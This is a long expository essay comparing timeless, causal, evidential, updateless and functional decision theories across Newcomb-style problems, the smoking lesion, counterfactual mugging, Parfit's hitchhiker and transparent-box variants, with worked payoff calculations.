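Much of the disagreement is about which node the agent imagines setting. Anna Salamon's 2009 post *Decision theory* compares three candidates, all of which use the same rules for interventions. An agent can set its act, its "innards" (the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions), or the output of the algorithm it is running. An agent that sets its act is a CDT agent and two-boxes. An agent that sets its innards one-boxes, because it reasons that the predictor would scan one-boxing innards and fill the box. An agent that sets the output of its algorithm, as Yudkowsky proposes, also one-boxes.

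Setting the innards gives Andy the right amount of money for a different reason. With this method, his state at 7 a.m. and everything that physically depends on it vary with the option, while a TDT agent holds that state fixed. The two methods give different advice when the other party has never examined the agent. In Salamon's example, the agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against Clippy, an artificial agent that cannot scan its opponent. Each player in this game does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that sets its innards will defect because its circuitry has no physical effect on Clippy. An agent that sets its algorithm's output will cooperate if it thinks Clippy is sufficiently likely to be running the same algorithm.

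Spohn sets a fourth kind of node, the agent's intention. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976 but came to find the usual excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality, "self-pitying". His model case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink, at noon tomorrow, a toxin that would make you ill for a few hours. She checks your intention with a brain scanner, and the money doesn't depend on whether you then drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't honestly form the intention tonight.

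Spohn solves this by giving the decision its own node, separate from the act. The decision happens before midnight, includes a resolve not to reconsider, and causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Someone choosing at that node should decide to drink, because $10,000 outweighs a few bad hours. In Newcomb's problem, likewise, an early decision causes both the prediction and the act, and the agent should decide to one-box. A diagram that omits the decision node will have an arrow running backwards from the act to the prediction, which Spohn attributes to the common cause the diagram leaves out. Every arrow in the full diagram is an ordinary causal one, so he still considers himself a causal decision theorist.

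The philosopher Ellery Eells had used a similar diagram in 1982 to defend two-boxing. In his version, another factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. An agent who knows its own state of mind has screened off that factor, so its act gives it no evidence about the box's contents. Spohn instead has the decision itself influence the prediction, and so defends one-boxing. This requires the agent to have decided before the predictor acts, even if it first hears of the game while standing in front of the boxes. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account. He suggests that people can be committed to a choice without having reflected on it, much as they have long believed that no polar bears live wild in Africa without ever having considered the question.

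Andy's case shows why TDT doesn't need this assumption. At 7 a.m. he may have no intention about the boxes, but his copy can still go through the same deliberation that he will go through at 8. The output of a computation has no date, so it doesn't have to exist in Andy's head before the prediction. Altair also distinguishes the two kinds of node by their results in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The approach in an earlier Spohn paper, from 2003, doesn't lead to mutual cooperation, whereas TDT does when the players know that they share a decision procedure.

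### Intervening on the output or conditioning on it

An agent that uses the logical node can either intervene on it or condition on it. Wei Dai, whose question had prompted *Ingredients*, noticed that Yudkowsky's theory was "causal" in this respect, because its agent intervenes on its output, and that his own was "evidential", because its agent conditions on it. To consider a strategy, Dai's agent provisionally assumes, as if it were an axiom, that its own program is logically equivalent to that strategy, then recalculates all its probabilities, including those for mathematical facts. Dai thought his version was simpler and wanted to know what the causal machinery was for.

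For Andy, conditioning on the output and intervening on it give the same result, because no arrows lead into the logical node in his diagram and an intervention has none to cut. The two methods can give different results when the output is evidence about something that influenced it. For example, a pedestrian may know that she only ever crosses when the road is clear. If she conditions on the output "cross" before looking, she will infer that the road is clear and that crossing is safe. If she intervenes on the output instead, her estimate of the chance of an oncoming car does not change.

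She can also block the bad inference by looking. What she sees is part of the input to her decision, and once she takes that input as known, she learns nothing more about the traffic from the output. Yudkowsky conditions on the agent's starting state for the same purpose. One reply to Dai suggested that the difference between the two versions might disappear if the agent screened off everything that went into its decision. The difference would remain for an agent that doesn't fully know its own starting state.

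## Correlations that count and correlations that do not

When Nozick published Newcomb's problem, he presented it alongside cases in which a gene causes both a disease and a liking for some harmless activity. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) recounts one in which the gene causes a horrible disease in middle age and a taste for academic careers. Someone who may have inherited it is deciding whether to go to graduate school. Staying away would be a sign that she doesn't have the gene, but it wouldn't get rid of it, so she may as well go if she wants to. Nozick asked one-boxers why it is right to take the dominant option here but not in Newcomb's problem. He also warned his fellow two-boxers that even if nobody can name a difference, someone still has to explain why one case looks clear and the other doesn't.

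Yudkowsky thinks later writers too often overlooked the question of whether Newcomb's problem differs from one in which an activity is merely correlated with a gene. Most two-boxers say it does not, and the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper remarked in 1978 that the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky replies that even a causal theorist has reason to treat them differently in advance. Before the predictor examines him, the theorist would gladly commit to one-boxing, because his commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. He has no such reason to commit to avoiding the activity, since he already has the gene or lacks it.

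In TDT, the prediction varies with the choice because it depends on the output of the agent's computation. The gene doesn't depend on that output, so TDT holds its probability fixed, however closely the gene and the choice are correlated.

### Chewing gum and throat abscesses

In Yudkowsky's example, a medical study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study then finds that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and gives these death rates:

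| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

In Yudkowsky's example, a gene causes abscesses and also makes people chew gum, so chewers die more often than people who don't chew. Yet gum helps both people with the gene and people without it, and a laboratory test confirms that it kills the bacteria responsible. Yudkowsky supposes that natural selection gave carriers the habit because it protects them.

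Philosophers call this kind of case Solomon's problem, after Gibbard and Harper's story about King Solomon, who wants to send for another man's wife. Uncharismatic rulers often do such things and are often overthrown, but the revolts result from their lack of charisma, not from such acts. The best-known version is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky prefers a version about chewing gum because smoking does cause cancer in reality, and people tend to let what they know override a puzzle's premises.

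His overall death rates, 90% for gum chewers and 10% for everyone else, are inconsistent with his table. The rate for chewers is an average of 89% and 8%, weighted by how many of them have the gene, so it can't be higher than 89%. The rate for everyone else is a weighted average of 99% and 11%, so it can't be lower than 11%. He also says that gum and abscesses are independent once the gene is known, but in his table gum lowers the death rate whether or not people have the gene. Neither error affects his argument.

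To get consistent figures, suppose that half the population has the gene, and that 95% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers chew gum. Then 95% of chewers are carriers, and so are 5% of non-chewers. An agent who follows the simplest form of EDT and doesn't know whether she has the gene conditions on each act:

EDT, chew: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% ≈ 85% risk of death

EDT, don't chew: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11% ≈ 15% risk of death

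She avoids gum, though it would have protected her in either case. A TDT agent with the same information sets the output of her decision computation to each option in turn. The gene doesn't depend on that output, so its probability stays at 50%:

TDT, chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5% risk of death

TDT, don't chew: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55% risk of death

She chews, and so does a CDT agent, who does the same sum. If the probability of having the gene is g instead of 50%, chewing lowers the risk by 3 + 7g percentage points, which is between 3 and 10. The agent's estimate of g therefore affects how much she expects the gum to help, but not whether she should chew it.

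### How a gene can be correlated with a decision

The story needs some explanation of why carriers and non-carriers decide differently. Yudkowsky points out that if everyone followed CDT, they would all start chewing as soon as they read the second study. Among people who had read it, chewing would then no longer be evidence of the gene.

He therefore imagines a world in which most people are instinctive evidential reasoners and avoid gum in order to convince themselves that they lack the gene. This habit is so harmful to carriers that a mutation spreads among them, and only among them, which makes them reason in another way. Call the evidential reasoning computation E, with the output "avoid gum", and the carriers' reasoning computation X, with the output "chew gum". The diagram then has these arrows:

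- gene → abscesses
- gene → act
- output of E → act
- output of X → act
- act → abscesses

The gene only determines which of the two computations a person's brain carries out. Carriers run X and everyone else runs E, so a person's act depends only on the output of the computation they run. No arrow runs from the gene to either output, because a computation has the same output whoever runs it. There is also no arrow from either output to the gene, so setting X to "avoid gum" does not change anyone's genes.

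Louie, one of the mutants, can accept all the statistics. If he finds himself chewing, he and anyone watching him should conclude that he probably has the gene. He could even work this out before deciding, because only carriers reason as he does. He would then be comparing an 89% risk with a 99% risk.

By the simple evidential argument, Louie would think, "If only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene." Yudkowsky objects that Louie is then imagining a different output of X in himself but the same output in every other carrier. If X output "avoid gum", all the carriers would avoid gum, and so would everyone else. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more carriers would die. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to two-boxers, who imagine Andy choosing differently from his exact copy.

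### The tickle defence

Evidential theorists can also recommend gum, and their best-known argument for it is the "tickle defence", which Yudkowsky credits to Eells. Suppose the gene makes people chew by giving them a craving. An agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she carries the gene, and chewing gives her no further evidence. If the craving reveals the gene perfectly, her risk is 89% if she chews and 99% if she doesn't. For someone who notices no craving, the risks are 8% and 11%. Both should chew. Yudkowsky adds a case in which one gene makes people like grapes and also makes them burst into flames. Someone who notices that she wants grapes may as well eat them.

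Not everyone can read their own motives so easily. Eells therefore extended the defence to an agent who makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about herself, reconsiders, and repeats this until her decision is stable. Yudkowsky complains that this "meta-tickle" procedure is complicated and not guaranteed to finish.

Neal, who defends CDT, finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people approve of smoking in the lesion case because they are reasoning causally, and that the defence is a later attempt to remove the causes from their reasoning. He also cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed's remark that someone who can feel the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion problem, because she no longer learns anything from the act.

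The defence also requires the gene to work through desires or beliefs that the agent can notice. Neal describes a world in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless but correlated with cancer. The lesion affects only which decision rule people find rational, so no one has a special craving to notice, and Neal concludes that smoking is again irrational under EDT. Louie's world has the same structure. An agent who knew which rule she followed before applying it could treat that as her tickle, but few people know this about themselves.

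Ahmed and Eells both reject the idea of a lesion that works this way. Ahmed argues that a realistic lesion must also promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation, which their decision rule couldn't explain. Eells argues that a rational person's choice of rule isn't subject to such influences. Neal answers Ahmed by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation. He replies to Eells that careful people can hold mistaken views about decision theory for decades, as the debate about Newcomb's problem has shown. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives the agent's decision theory a variable of its own but assumes that the lesion doesn't affect it. TDT recommends smoking whether or not the lesion affects the agent's decision theory, because the lesion doesn't depend on the agent's output in either case.

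Eells applies the same defence to Newcomb's problem, arguing for two-boxing on the grounds that an agent who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more from her act. Most decision theorists at the time favoured two-boxing, so they counted this as a point for the defence. Yudkowsky wants a theory on which an agent both chews gum and takes only one box. He concedes that using the defence in one problem but not the other requires a reason.

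Suppose an agent knows everything about her starting state, including her genes, but hasn't yet worked out what she will decide. She can learn nothing more about her genes from her decision, but she can still learn what an exact copy of her decided an hour ago, just as the inspector can still learn from the calculator in Mongolia what the one on Neptune will show. Knowing her starting state therefore removes the correlation between her decision and her genes, but not the correlation between her decision and her copy's. This is the best answer TDT has to Nozick's question, and it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a craving.

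### A predictor that reads genes

The two problems can be combined by having the predictor test a blood sample for a gene correlated with two-boxing and leave the opaque box empty if it finds the gene. The online post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) considers such a predictor, with a correlation of 99.9%. It defends a version of functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, and recommends taking both boxes and hoping not to have the gene.

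TDT gives the same advice. Suppose that half the population has the gene and that the predictor is right about 99.9% of one-boxers and 99.9% of two-boxers. An agent who doesn't know her own genes can calculate as follows:

| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $999,000 | $2,000 |
| TDT, predictor reads a gene | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| TDT, predictor follows the agent's reasoning | $999,000 | $2,000 |

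The predictor's record is the same in every row. EDT uses only that record, but a TDT agent also needs to know how the predictor achieves it.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an online essay written partly in reply to Yudkowsky, argues that theories such as TDT should give the evidential answer even when genes are involved. One of its thought experiments offers a choice between two buttons. Everyone who presses A has a gene that gives them a life expectancy of 100, and everyone who presses B has a gene that kills them at 40 on average. A perfect predictor confirms that the buttons and genes always match in this way. The essay recommends pressing A, even if that means paying a good deal. One objection is that nobody can choose her own genes. The essay replies that nobody can change what is in the opaque box either, yet one-boxers "choose" a full one.

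A TDT agent's choice depends on why the genes match the buttons. If the predictor worked through each person's reasoning before birth and assigned genes accordingly, her gene depends on the output of her computation, and she should press A. If people inherit the genes and the genes then influence their choices, her output has no effect on which gene she has, so she would press B for a dollar.

A defender of the essay can object that she is then imagining something that never happens, a person with the short-lived gene pressing A. She has to accept this. When she supposes a different output, she holds fixed the arithmetic and the physical causes, but not every regularity in the population. An evidential theorist holds this one fixed too, and observing people who press the buttons will not show which of them is right.

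But the essay also limits its argument, which brings it closer to TDT. It accepts that pressing A for evidential reasons would be foolish if carriers of the good gene pressed A without thinking and only people with the bad gene *reasoned* their way to it. It also says that a medical study can guide a reader's choice only as far as its subjects resemble her, including in whether they knew what she knows. So even on the evidential view, the relevant correlation is the one among people who decide as she does, which may differ from the correlation across the whole population.

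In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues against FDT using a predictor that reads genes. He considers the proposal that an agent should ask what she would expect if she *learned* that her algorithm one-boxes. Learning this would make her think she has the lucky gene, so the proposal implies that she should one-box. For the same reason, it implies that she shouldn't smoke in the lesion case. One possible repair is for the agent to consider only what other algorithms would do. He then imagines an algorithm that checks people for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. In that case, the repaired rule also implies that people shouldn't smoke.

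His cases do show that conditioning on the output isn't enough. A TDT agent intervenes on her output instead, and in his example no arrow runs from it to the checking algorithm, whose input is the state of her lungs. If she reasoned differently, the algorithm would still find the same lesion, so she should smoke. Deciding where the arrows go is easy here because the story describes the checking algorithm completely. But his broader complaint is that FDT has no general method for cases where two algorithms are similar but not identical.

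### A predictor that goes by nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running the agent's algorithm. The predictor might only ask where people come from, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. It might know how the agent behaved in the past, or it might have painted the transparent box her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it behind. Its predictions need only be slightly more accurate than chance.

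MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. He thinks this removes much of FDT's appeal, because the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The objection applies equally to TDT.

It is weaker if the agent knows how the predictor works. Suppose that 70% of Scots one-box, 70% of the English two-box, and the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody English. A Scot who knows this can tell that her box is full. Her choice gives her no further evidence, so under EDT, CDT and TDT she should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Neal makes the same criticism of a published story about a game-show oracle. The oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and she is. If she knows that such students nearly always two-box, she can work out before choosing that her box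 is empty.

The theories disagree only if the agent doesn't know which category the predictor uses, or what people in her category usually do. An evidential agent who knows only that the predictor is right 70% of the time compares $700,000 with $301,000 and takes one box. Neal shows by calculation that this ignorance is realistic. In his examples, a participant with some private information about herself still thinks the predictor is right between 56% and 74% of the time, which is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

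TDT may still recommend one-boxing here, depending on how the predictor learned that Scots tend to one-box. Suppose the predictor looked at 1,000 earlier Scottish players and fills the box for Scots if most of those players one-boxed. Suppose also that 100 of them reasoned exactly as the present player does, and that 630 of the other 900 one-boxed. If her computation outputs "one-box", the total is 730, and if it outputs "two-box", the total is 630. The box is full either way, so TDT recommends two-boxing. But if 500 of the 1,000 reasoned as she does, and 350 of the others one-boxed, the totals are 850 and 350. Her computation's output now determines whether most of the players one-boxed, and therefore whether her box is full, so TDT recommends one-boxing.

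This follows from Yudkowsky's treatment of Louie, where a different output of X would have changed the behaviour of every carrier and therefore the statistics. *Pragmatic FDT* argues more simply that a prediction based on nationality doesn't depend on what the agent decides, so she should two-box, and that any Scot who one-boxes overestimates the predictor. It adds that as Scots come to realise this, they will get the best result, because the predictor will expect them to take one box and they will take two. That works only while the predictor relies on old data. Once it learns what Scots now do, it will leave their boxes empty.

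Neal also thinks that the right choice depends on the method of prediction, though he reaches this view from CDT. He recommends taking both boxes if the predictor relies on the category a participant belongs to. But nearly perfect prediction, he argues, would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and on a functionalist view of the mind the simulation would also be conscious. Someone facing the boxes then couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so CDT can recommend one-boxing. MacAskill may be right that people first react to Newcomb's problem without considering the predictor's method, but both Neal and defenders of TDT revise that reaction once they know more.

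### The charge of arbitrary discontinuity

MacAskill's next objection is that no sharp line separates a mere statistical regularity from a prediction. He imagines a physical process, much like the lesion, that tends both to make people one-box and to put money in their boxes. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. But if the process works through another agent, who sees that someone has the one-boxing trait and fills that person's box, MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to recommend one-boxing. He can't see why the extra agent should make such a difference.

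He then imagines making the process a little more complicated and a little more like a predictor at each step. At some step FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could affect what someone ought to do.

The extra agent by itself need not change TDT's advice. If he looks only at the trait, he is a gene-reading predictor, and a TDT agent takes both boxes as before. She one-boxes only if the predictor also works out what her reasoning will lead to, or relies on something else that depends on it. He can do this without understanding what he is doing, just as a pocket calculator can multiply without understanding multiplication.

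Any theory that picks the best option will have such a sudden switch. EDT switches to taking one box when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. A CDT agent switches too if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the predictor will wait, watch her choice and fill the box accordingly.

TDT's advice can also switch where little is at stake. Let g again be the probability that the predictor follows the agent's reasoning, and suppose that otherwise it fills the box at random. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × g − $1,000 more than two-boxing. At g = 0.09%, two-boxing is better by $100, and at g = 0.11%, one-boxing is better by $100. The advice changes suddenly at g = 0.1%, even though the values of the options change smoothly.

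*Pragmatic FDT* defends the switch in another way and says there can be more than one. Its version of FDT starts from CDT's advice and departs from it only if the agent can find a match between her decisions and something else in the world, and can gain by acting on that match. The post applies this rule to a series of increasingly capable predictors:

| Predictor | Advice in *Pragmatic FDT* |
|---|---|
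| Goes by nationality | Two-box |
| A shrewd human with good instincts | Usually two-box |
| Simulates the agent | One-box |
| Simulates an agent clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation | One-box if simulated, two-box if real |

On this view, each switch happens where a useful match appears or changes. In the last row, the real agent and the simulated one have different information, so their computations have different inputs, and TDT allows them to give different outputs.

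The advice about the shrewd human is harder to reconcile with TDT. The post argues that gut instinct is too limited to reward a real commitment to one-boxing. But with the standard prizes, a TDT agent needs her output to raise the probability of a full box by only a tenth of a percentage point for one-boxing to be worthwhile. A perceptive person who has talked to her for an hour can surely predict her well enough for that, unless his guess rests entirely on things like her accent.

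MacAskill can still object that the smooth version of the switch assumes a value for g, which nobody knows how to find in intermediate cases. The value is clear for an exact copy and for a blood test. For predictors in between, it depends on how much of a person's reasoning a crude model of her shares, and Yudkowsky called his way of drawing that arrow somewhat ad hoc. Without a better method, two TDT agents could agree about every physical detail of the shrewd human and still disagree about whether he is above or below the threshold.

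## What the agent has already observed

Andy learns from the recording that his box is either full or empty, but not which. Like Andy, most of the agents so far choose without having seen what the predictor did. If the recording revealed whether the box was full, he would know how much money was in front of him before he chose, and a decision theory has to specify whether he should use that knowledge when he compares his options.

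As Yudkowsky first described TDT, the agent conditions on everything it has observed before comparing the possible outputs of its computation. His 2009 formula takes the "rest of the universe" as given, which includes whatever the agent has seen. This is usually sensible, since a pedestrian who has looked both ways should use what she saw to decide whether to cross.

Conditioning on an observation removes every possibility that the observation rules out. This does no harm if the agent's output would have made no difference in those possibilities, but it can lead to a worse outcome if a predictor was relying on the output there.

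### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the online discussions of TDT, devised a case that isolates the problem. A predictor whom the agent knows to be honest and accurate tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is now asking for the $100.

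Before the toss, being someone who pays looks like a bargain:

Pay: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse: $0

After the toss, paying leaves the agent $100 worse off than refusing. Before the toss, paying is the better plan as long as it raises the chance of the prize on heads by more than one percentage point, so the two calculations can give different answers even when the predictor is imperfect.

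A TDT agent draws an arrow from the output of its computation to the prediction, as in Newcomb's problem, but none to the coin. Once the agent has conditioned on tails, the coin stays at tails whichever output the agent considers. Setting the output to "pay" still changes the prediction, but the prediction affects the agent's winnings only on heads, so the agent refuses to pay.

Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that he had no general theory under which the agent pays, although he was sure that paying was right. He thought it the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning that an agent able to rewrite its own decision rule would choose a rule under which it pays. But the agent already knows it has lost the toss when the predictor asks it to pay. Yudkowsky wanted to decide as if he didn't know this, and he had no formal account of how a choice made with one set of beliefs should follow the choice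 he would have made with another.

### Two transparent boxes

Gibbard and Harper also told a story against one-boxers, which Yudkowsky quotes at length. The subject takes the opaque box first, looks inside, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 in the other box as well. Of a million subjects, 1% have found a million dollars, and only 100 of those 10,000 went on to take the $1,000. The others said that if they were the sort of person who took it, they wouldn't be millionaires. Gibbard and Harper found this absurd, because these people already had the million. They concluded that the argument from one-boxers' wealth must also be flawed in the original problem.

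The version in *Functional Decision Theory* is easier to calculate with. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and she puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if she expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

If the agent holds fixed what it sees, the sum is short:

Leave the $1,000: $1,000,000

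Take both: $1,001,000

EDT and CDT agents both reason in this way and take both boxes. An EDT agent one-boxes when it can't see inside, but once it has seen the money, it learns nothing more about the money from its own act.

The other method is to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies. The table also covers a stricter game from the computer scientist Gary Drescher, in which the predictor fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 whether that box is full or empty. In both games she is wrong 1% of the time.

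| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Expected payoff, first game | Expected payoff, Drescher's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take both | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 | $10,010 |

In the first game, the best policy leaves the $1,000 when the large box is full and takes it when the large box is empty. Taking both boxes every time is worth about $979,000 less, because the predictor nearly always predicts it. In Drescher's game, the best policy leaves the $1,000 even when the agent can see that the large box is empty, so the agent gets nothing once in a hundred games.

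### Whether timeless decision theory leaves the thousand

Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion that Gibbard and Harper called absurd. He writes that any reflectively consistent decision theory would necessarily pass up the thousand. He also says that TDT is meant to agree with Gloria, an imaginary agent who always makes the choice with the best payoff, on every fully understood decision-determined problem. In a decision-determined problem, the outcome depends only on the choice the agent is disposed to make, whatever reasoning leads to it.

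It is unclear whether the procedure in the 2010 paper does this. The paper never applies the procedure to transparent boxes, and its verbal description doesn't explain what to do about money the agent can already see. The paper also gives no formal algorithm that would settle the question.

When the agent sets the logical node, its calculation can override what it has already observed. Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. The agent sees that the large box is full and conditions on that. Then it sets its output to "take both" and recomputes whatever depends on that output. The content of the large box depends on it through the prediction, so the box becomes empty in the agent's calculation, even while the agent is looking at a full one.

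Contents recomputed, leave the $1,000: $1,000,000

Contents recomputed, take both: $1,000

An agent that recomputes the box's contents for each option leaves the thousand, while an agent that treats the contents as settled under both options takes it. Both can claim to follow the 2009 formula, because it is unclear whether "the rest of the universe" includes a box whose content depends on the output. The ordinary rule for interventions favours recomputing. But if the predictor can make mistakes, an agent that recomputes must also judge whether the full box is one of them, which depends partly on what it expects to choose.

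### Parfit's hitchhiker

The same question arises in a less artificial story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller's car has broken down in the desert at night, and the only other driver around stops. She has no money with her, so she offers to pay him once they reach her home. She can't lie convincingly, and she knows that she never does what will be worse for her. Once she is home, paying will be worse for her. The driver sees that she won't pay and leaves her there.

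In Yudkowsky's version, the reward is $100, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the driver cares only about money. He gains $80 if she pays and loses $20 if she doesn't, so he should pick her up if he thinks the chance of payment is above 20%. Yudkowsky says he might as well be sorting black boxes into those that produce $100 when someone carries them out of the desert and those that produce nothing. He isn't rewarding irrationality or judging her character.

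Yudkowsky imagines the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades studying facial expressions, so that the driver judges the hitchhiker by her face rather than her record. This matters because a CDT agent will pay to protect her reputation, since paying now causes people to trust her later.

Suppose the traveller has reached town. Paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing if she holds that fact fixed, but if she is choosing a policy, paying in town gets her there. Paying can be the better policy even if the driver isn't especially perceptive. If her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, the policy only has to raise her chance of rescue by a hundredth of a percentage point.

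*Functional Decision Theory* raises the price of the ride to $1,000 and has the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy. It argues that this version is the transparent Newcomb problem in another form. In both, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. The paper suggests that the wording may be responsible, since one story is about cash in a box and the other is about a dying person who comes to owe a debt to their rescuer.

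Yudkowsky's statements about the hitchhiker are not entirely consistent. In 2009 he listed it among the problems TDT had solved, while admitting he was stuck on the coin toss. Recomputing the agent's observations would explain the difference. The driver's decision depends on the traveller's output, so setting that output to "refuse" puts her back in the desert, whereas the coin doesn't depend on anyone's output and stays at tails. This fits his statement at the time that TDT worked where the other party's decision was a function of the agent's own choice in that particular case.

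The 2010 paper is more cautious. It notes that the real hitchhiker's fate depends on more than what she is disposed to do. Some people blush more easily than others, and someone who sincerely but wrongly believed that she would pay might get the ride and keep the $100. Gloria, the ideal agent, therefore declines to answer unless the driver is a perfect predictor. The paper gives no TDT calculation for this case.

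On the evidence of these texts, TDT refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and its author intended it to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and leave the visible thousand dollars in transparent Newcomb. Anyone who says TDT fails in the last two cases is assuming that observations stay fixed whatever output the agent considers. That is a natural reading of "conditions on its observations", but not the only one.

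### Updateless decision theory

The successors to TDT avoid the ambiguity by not conditioning on observations. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Wei Dai published in 2009, proposed what later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives all its memories and sensory data as input and has to return an output. The algorithm also has a list of programs, each describing a way the world might run. For each output it could return on this input, it works out how all these programs would run, and it returns the output with the best expected result. It never removes a program from the list because of what it has observed.

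In Dai's treatment of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. (His predictor asks for money on heads, so the sides here are swapped to match the version above.)

Pay on tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

Refuse on tails: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

The difference is $4,950, as it was before the toss. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, because that is the input it is responding to. It still includes in its calculation the program in which the coin lands heads, because the predictor in that program predicts what the agent does on tails.

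Dai uses an urn holding five red balls and five white ones to show that an agent like this can still learn from experience. The agent sees the balls drawn one at a time and is scored on how accurately it states the probability that the next one will be red. Suppose the first ball is red. In the possible orders that begin with a white ball, the agent never receives the input "red" and nobody is predicting its answer to that input, so these orders contribute the same score whatever it says. Only the orders that begin with red affect the comparison, and in four-ninths of these the second ball is also red. The agent therefore says 4/9, as it would if it had conditioned on the first draw.

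An agent can safely use an observation to rule out a possibility if its response to that observation has no effect in that possibility. This is always true for the urn, but it is false for the coin in the mugging because a predictor there acts on how it expects the agent to respond.

### From outputs to policies

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, separate two ideas in Dai's theory, which they call policy selection and logical counterfactuals. They illustrate policy selection with a blackmail case. A researcher who can perfectly predict an artificial agent from its source code has written a computer virus. If he releases it, it will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He dislikes risk, so he releases it only if he is confident the agent will pay.

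In the blackmail problem, a researcher releases a virus and demands payment only if he predicts that the agent will pay. Once the virus is released, paying costs less than refusing, so a CDT agent pays, and the researcher, predicting this, releases the virus. An agent that selects policies chooses to refuse, because agents who would refuse never face the demand. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by selecting policies, because "do whatever conditioning would recommend" is always one of the available policies. An agent that always conditions on its observations, however, can't always make the choices that the best policy would require.

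In a second version, the researcher works from the agent's original source code, which he copied before the agent could commit itself to anything. A causal agent that selects policies still pays, because no policy it adopts now has any causal effect on what he reads in the old code. To avoid paying, it also needs TDT's idea that the code and the agent produce the same output because they carry out the same computation.

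FDT combines the two ideas, though not quite in the way that this division suggests. L is again the output of the agent's computation, and Lₓ is its output when the input is the observation x. The three rules are then:

TDT, with x held fixed: expected utility of a = sum over all outcomes o of u(o) × P(o | x, do(L = a))

FDT: expected utility of a = sum over all outcomes o of u(o) × P(o | do(Lₓ = a))

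Policy selection: expected utility of a policy = sum over all outcomes o of u(o) × P(o | do(the agent follows that policy))

In the FDT formula, the observation is no longer something the agent takes as known about the world. It only determines which node the agent sets. *Functional Decision Theory* works through this with an agent called Fiona, who sees two full boxes and sets the node for "what I do on seeing them full". If she sets it to "take both", the predictor has probably left the large box empty, and Fiona is probably looking at an empty box, so that a different node controls her act. If q is the probability that she would take both on seeing the large box empty, her options compare as follows:

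Leave the $1,000: $990,000 + $10 × q

Take both: $10,010 + $990 × q

The paper misprints the $10,010. Fiona leaves the thousand whatever q is. When q = 1, these are the $990,010 and $11,000 payoffs in the table above.

Fiona has chosen an act for one observation rather than a policy covering all of them. In a footnote, the authors say they prefer the version with policies and that the difference matters in certain problems with several agents. Drescher's game shows how it can matter. Suppose Fiona sees a full box and assumes that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. Leaving the $1,000 is then worth $10,990 and taking it is worth $11,000, so she takes it. If she considers the empty box while assuming that she takes both on seeing a full one, she again takes both. She is stuck at $11,000, though changing both answers together would be worth $990,000. Dai's first version had the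 same weakness, and in 2010 he revised it so that the agent chooses all its responses at once.

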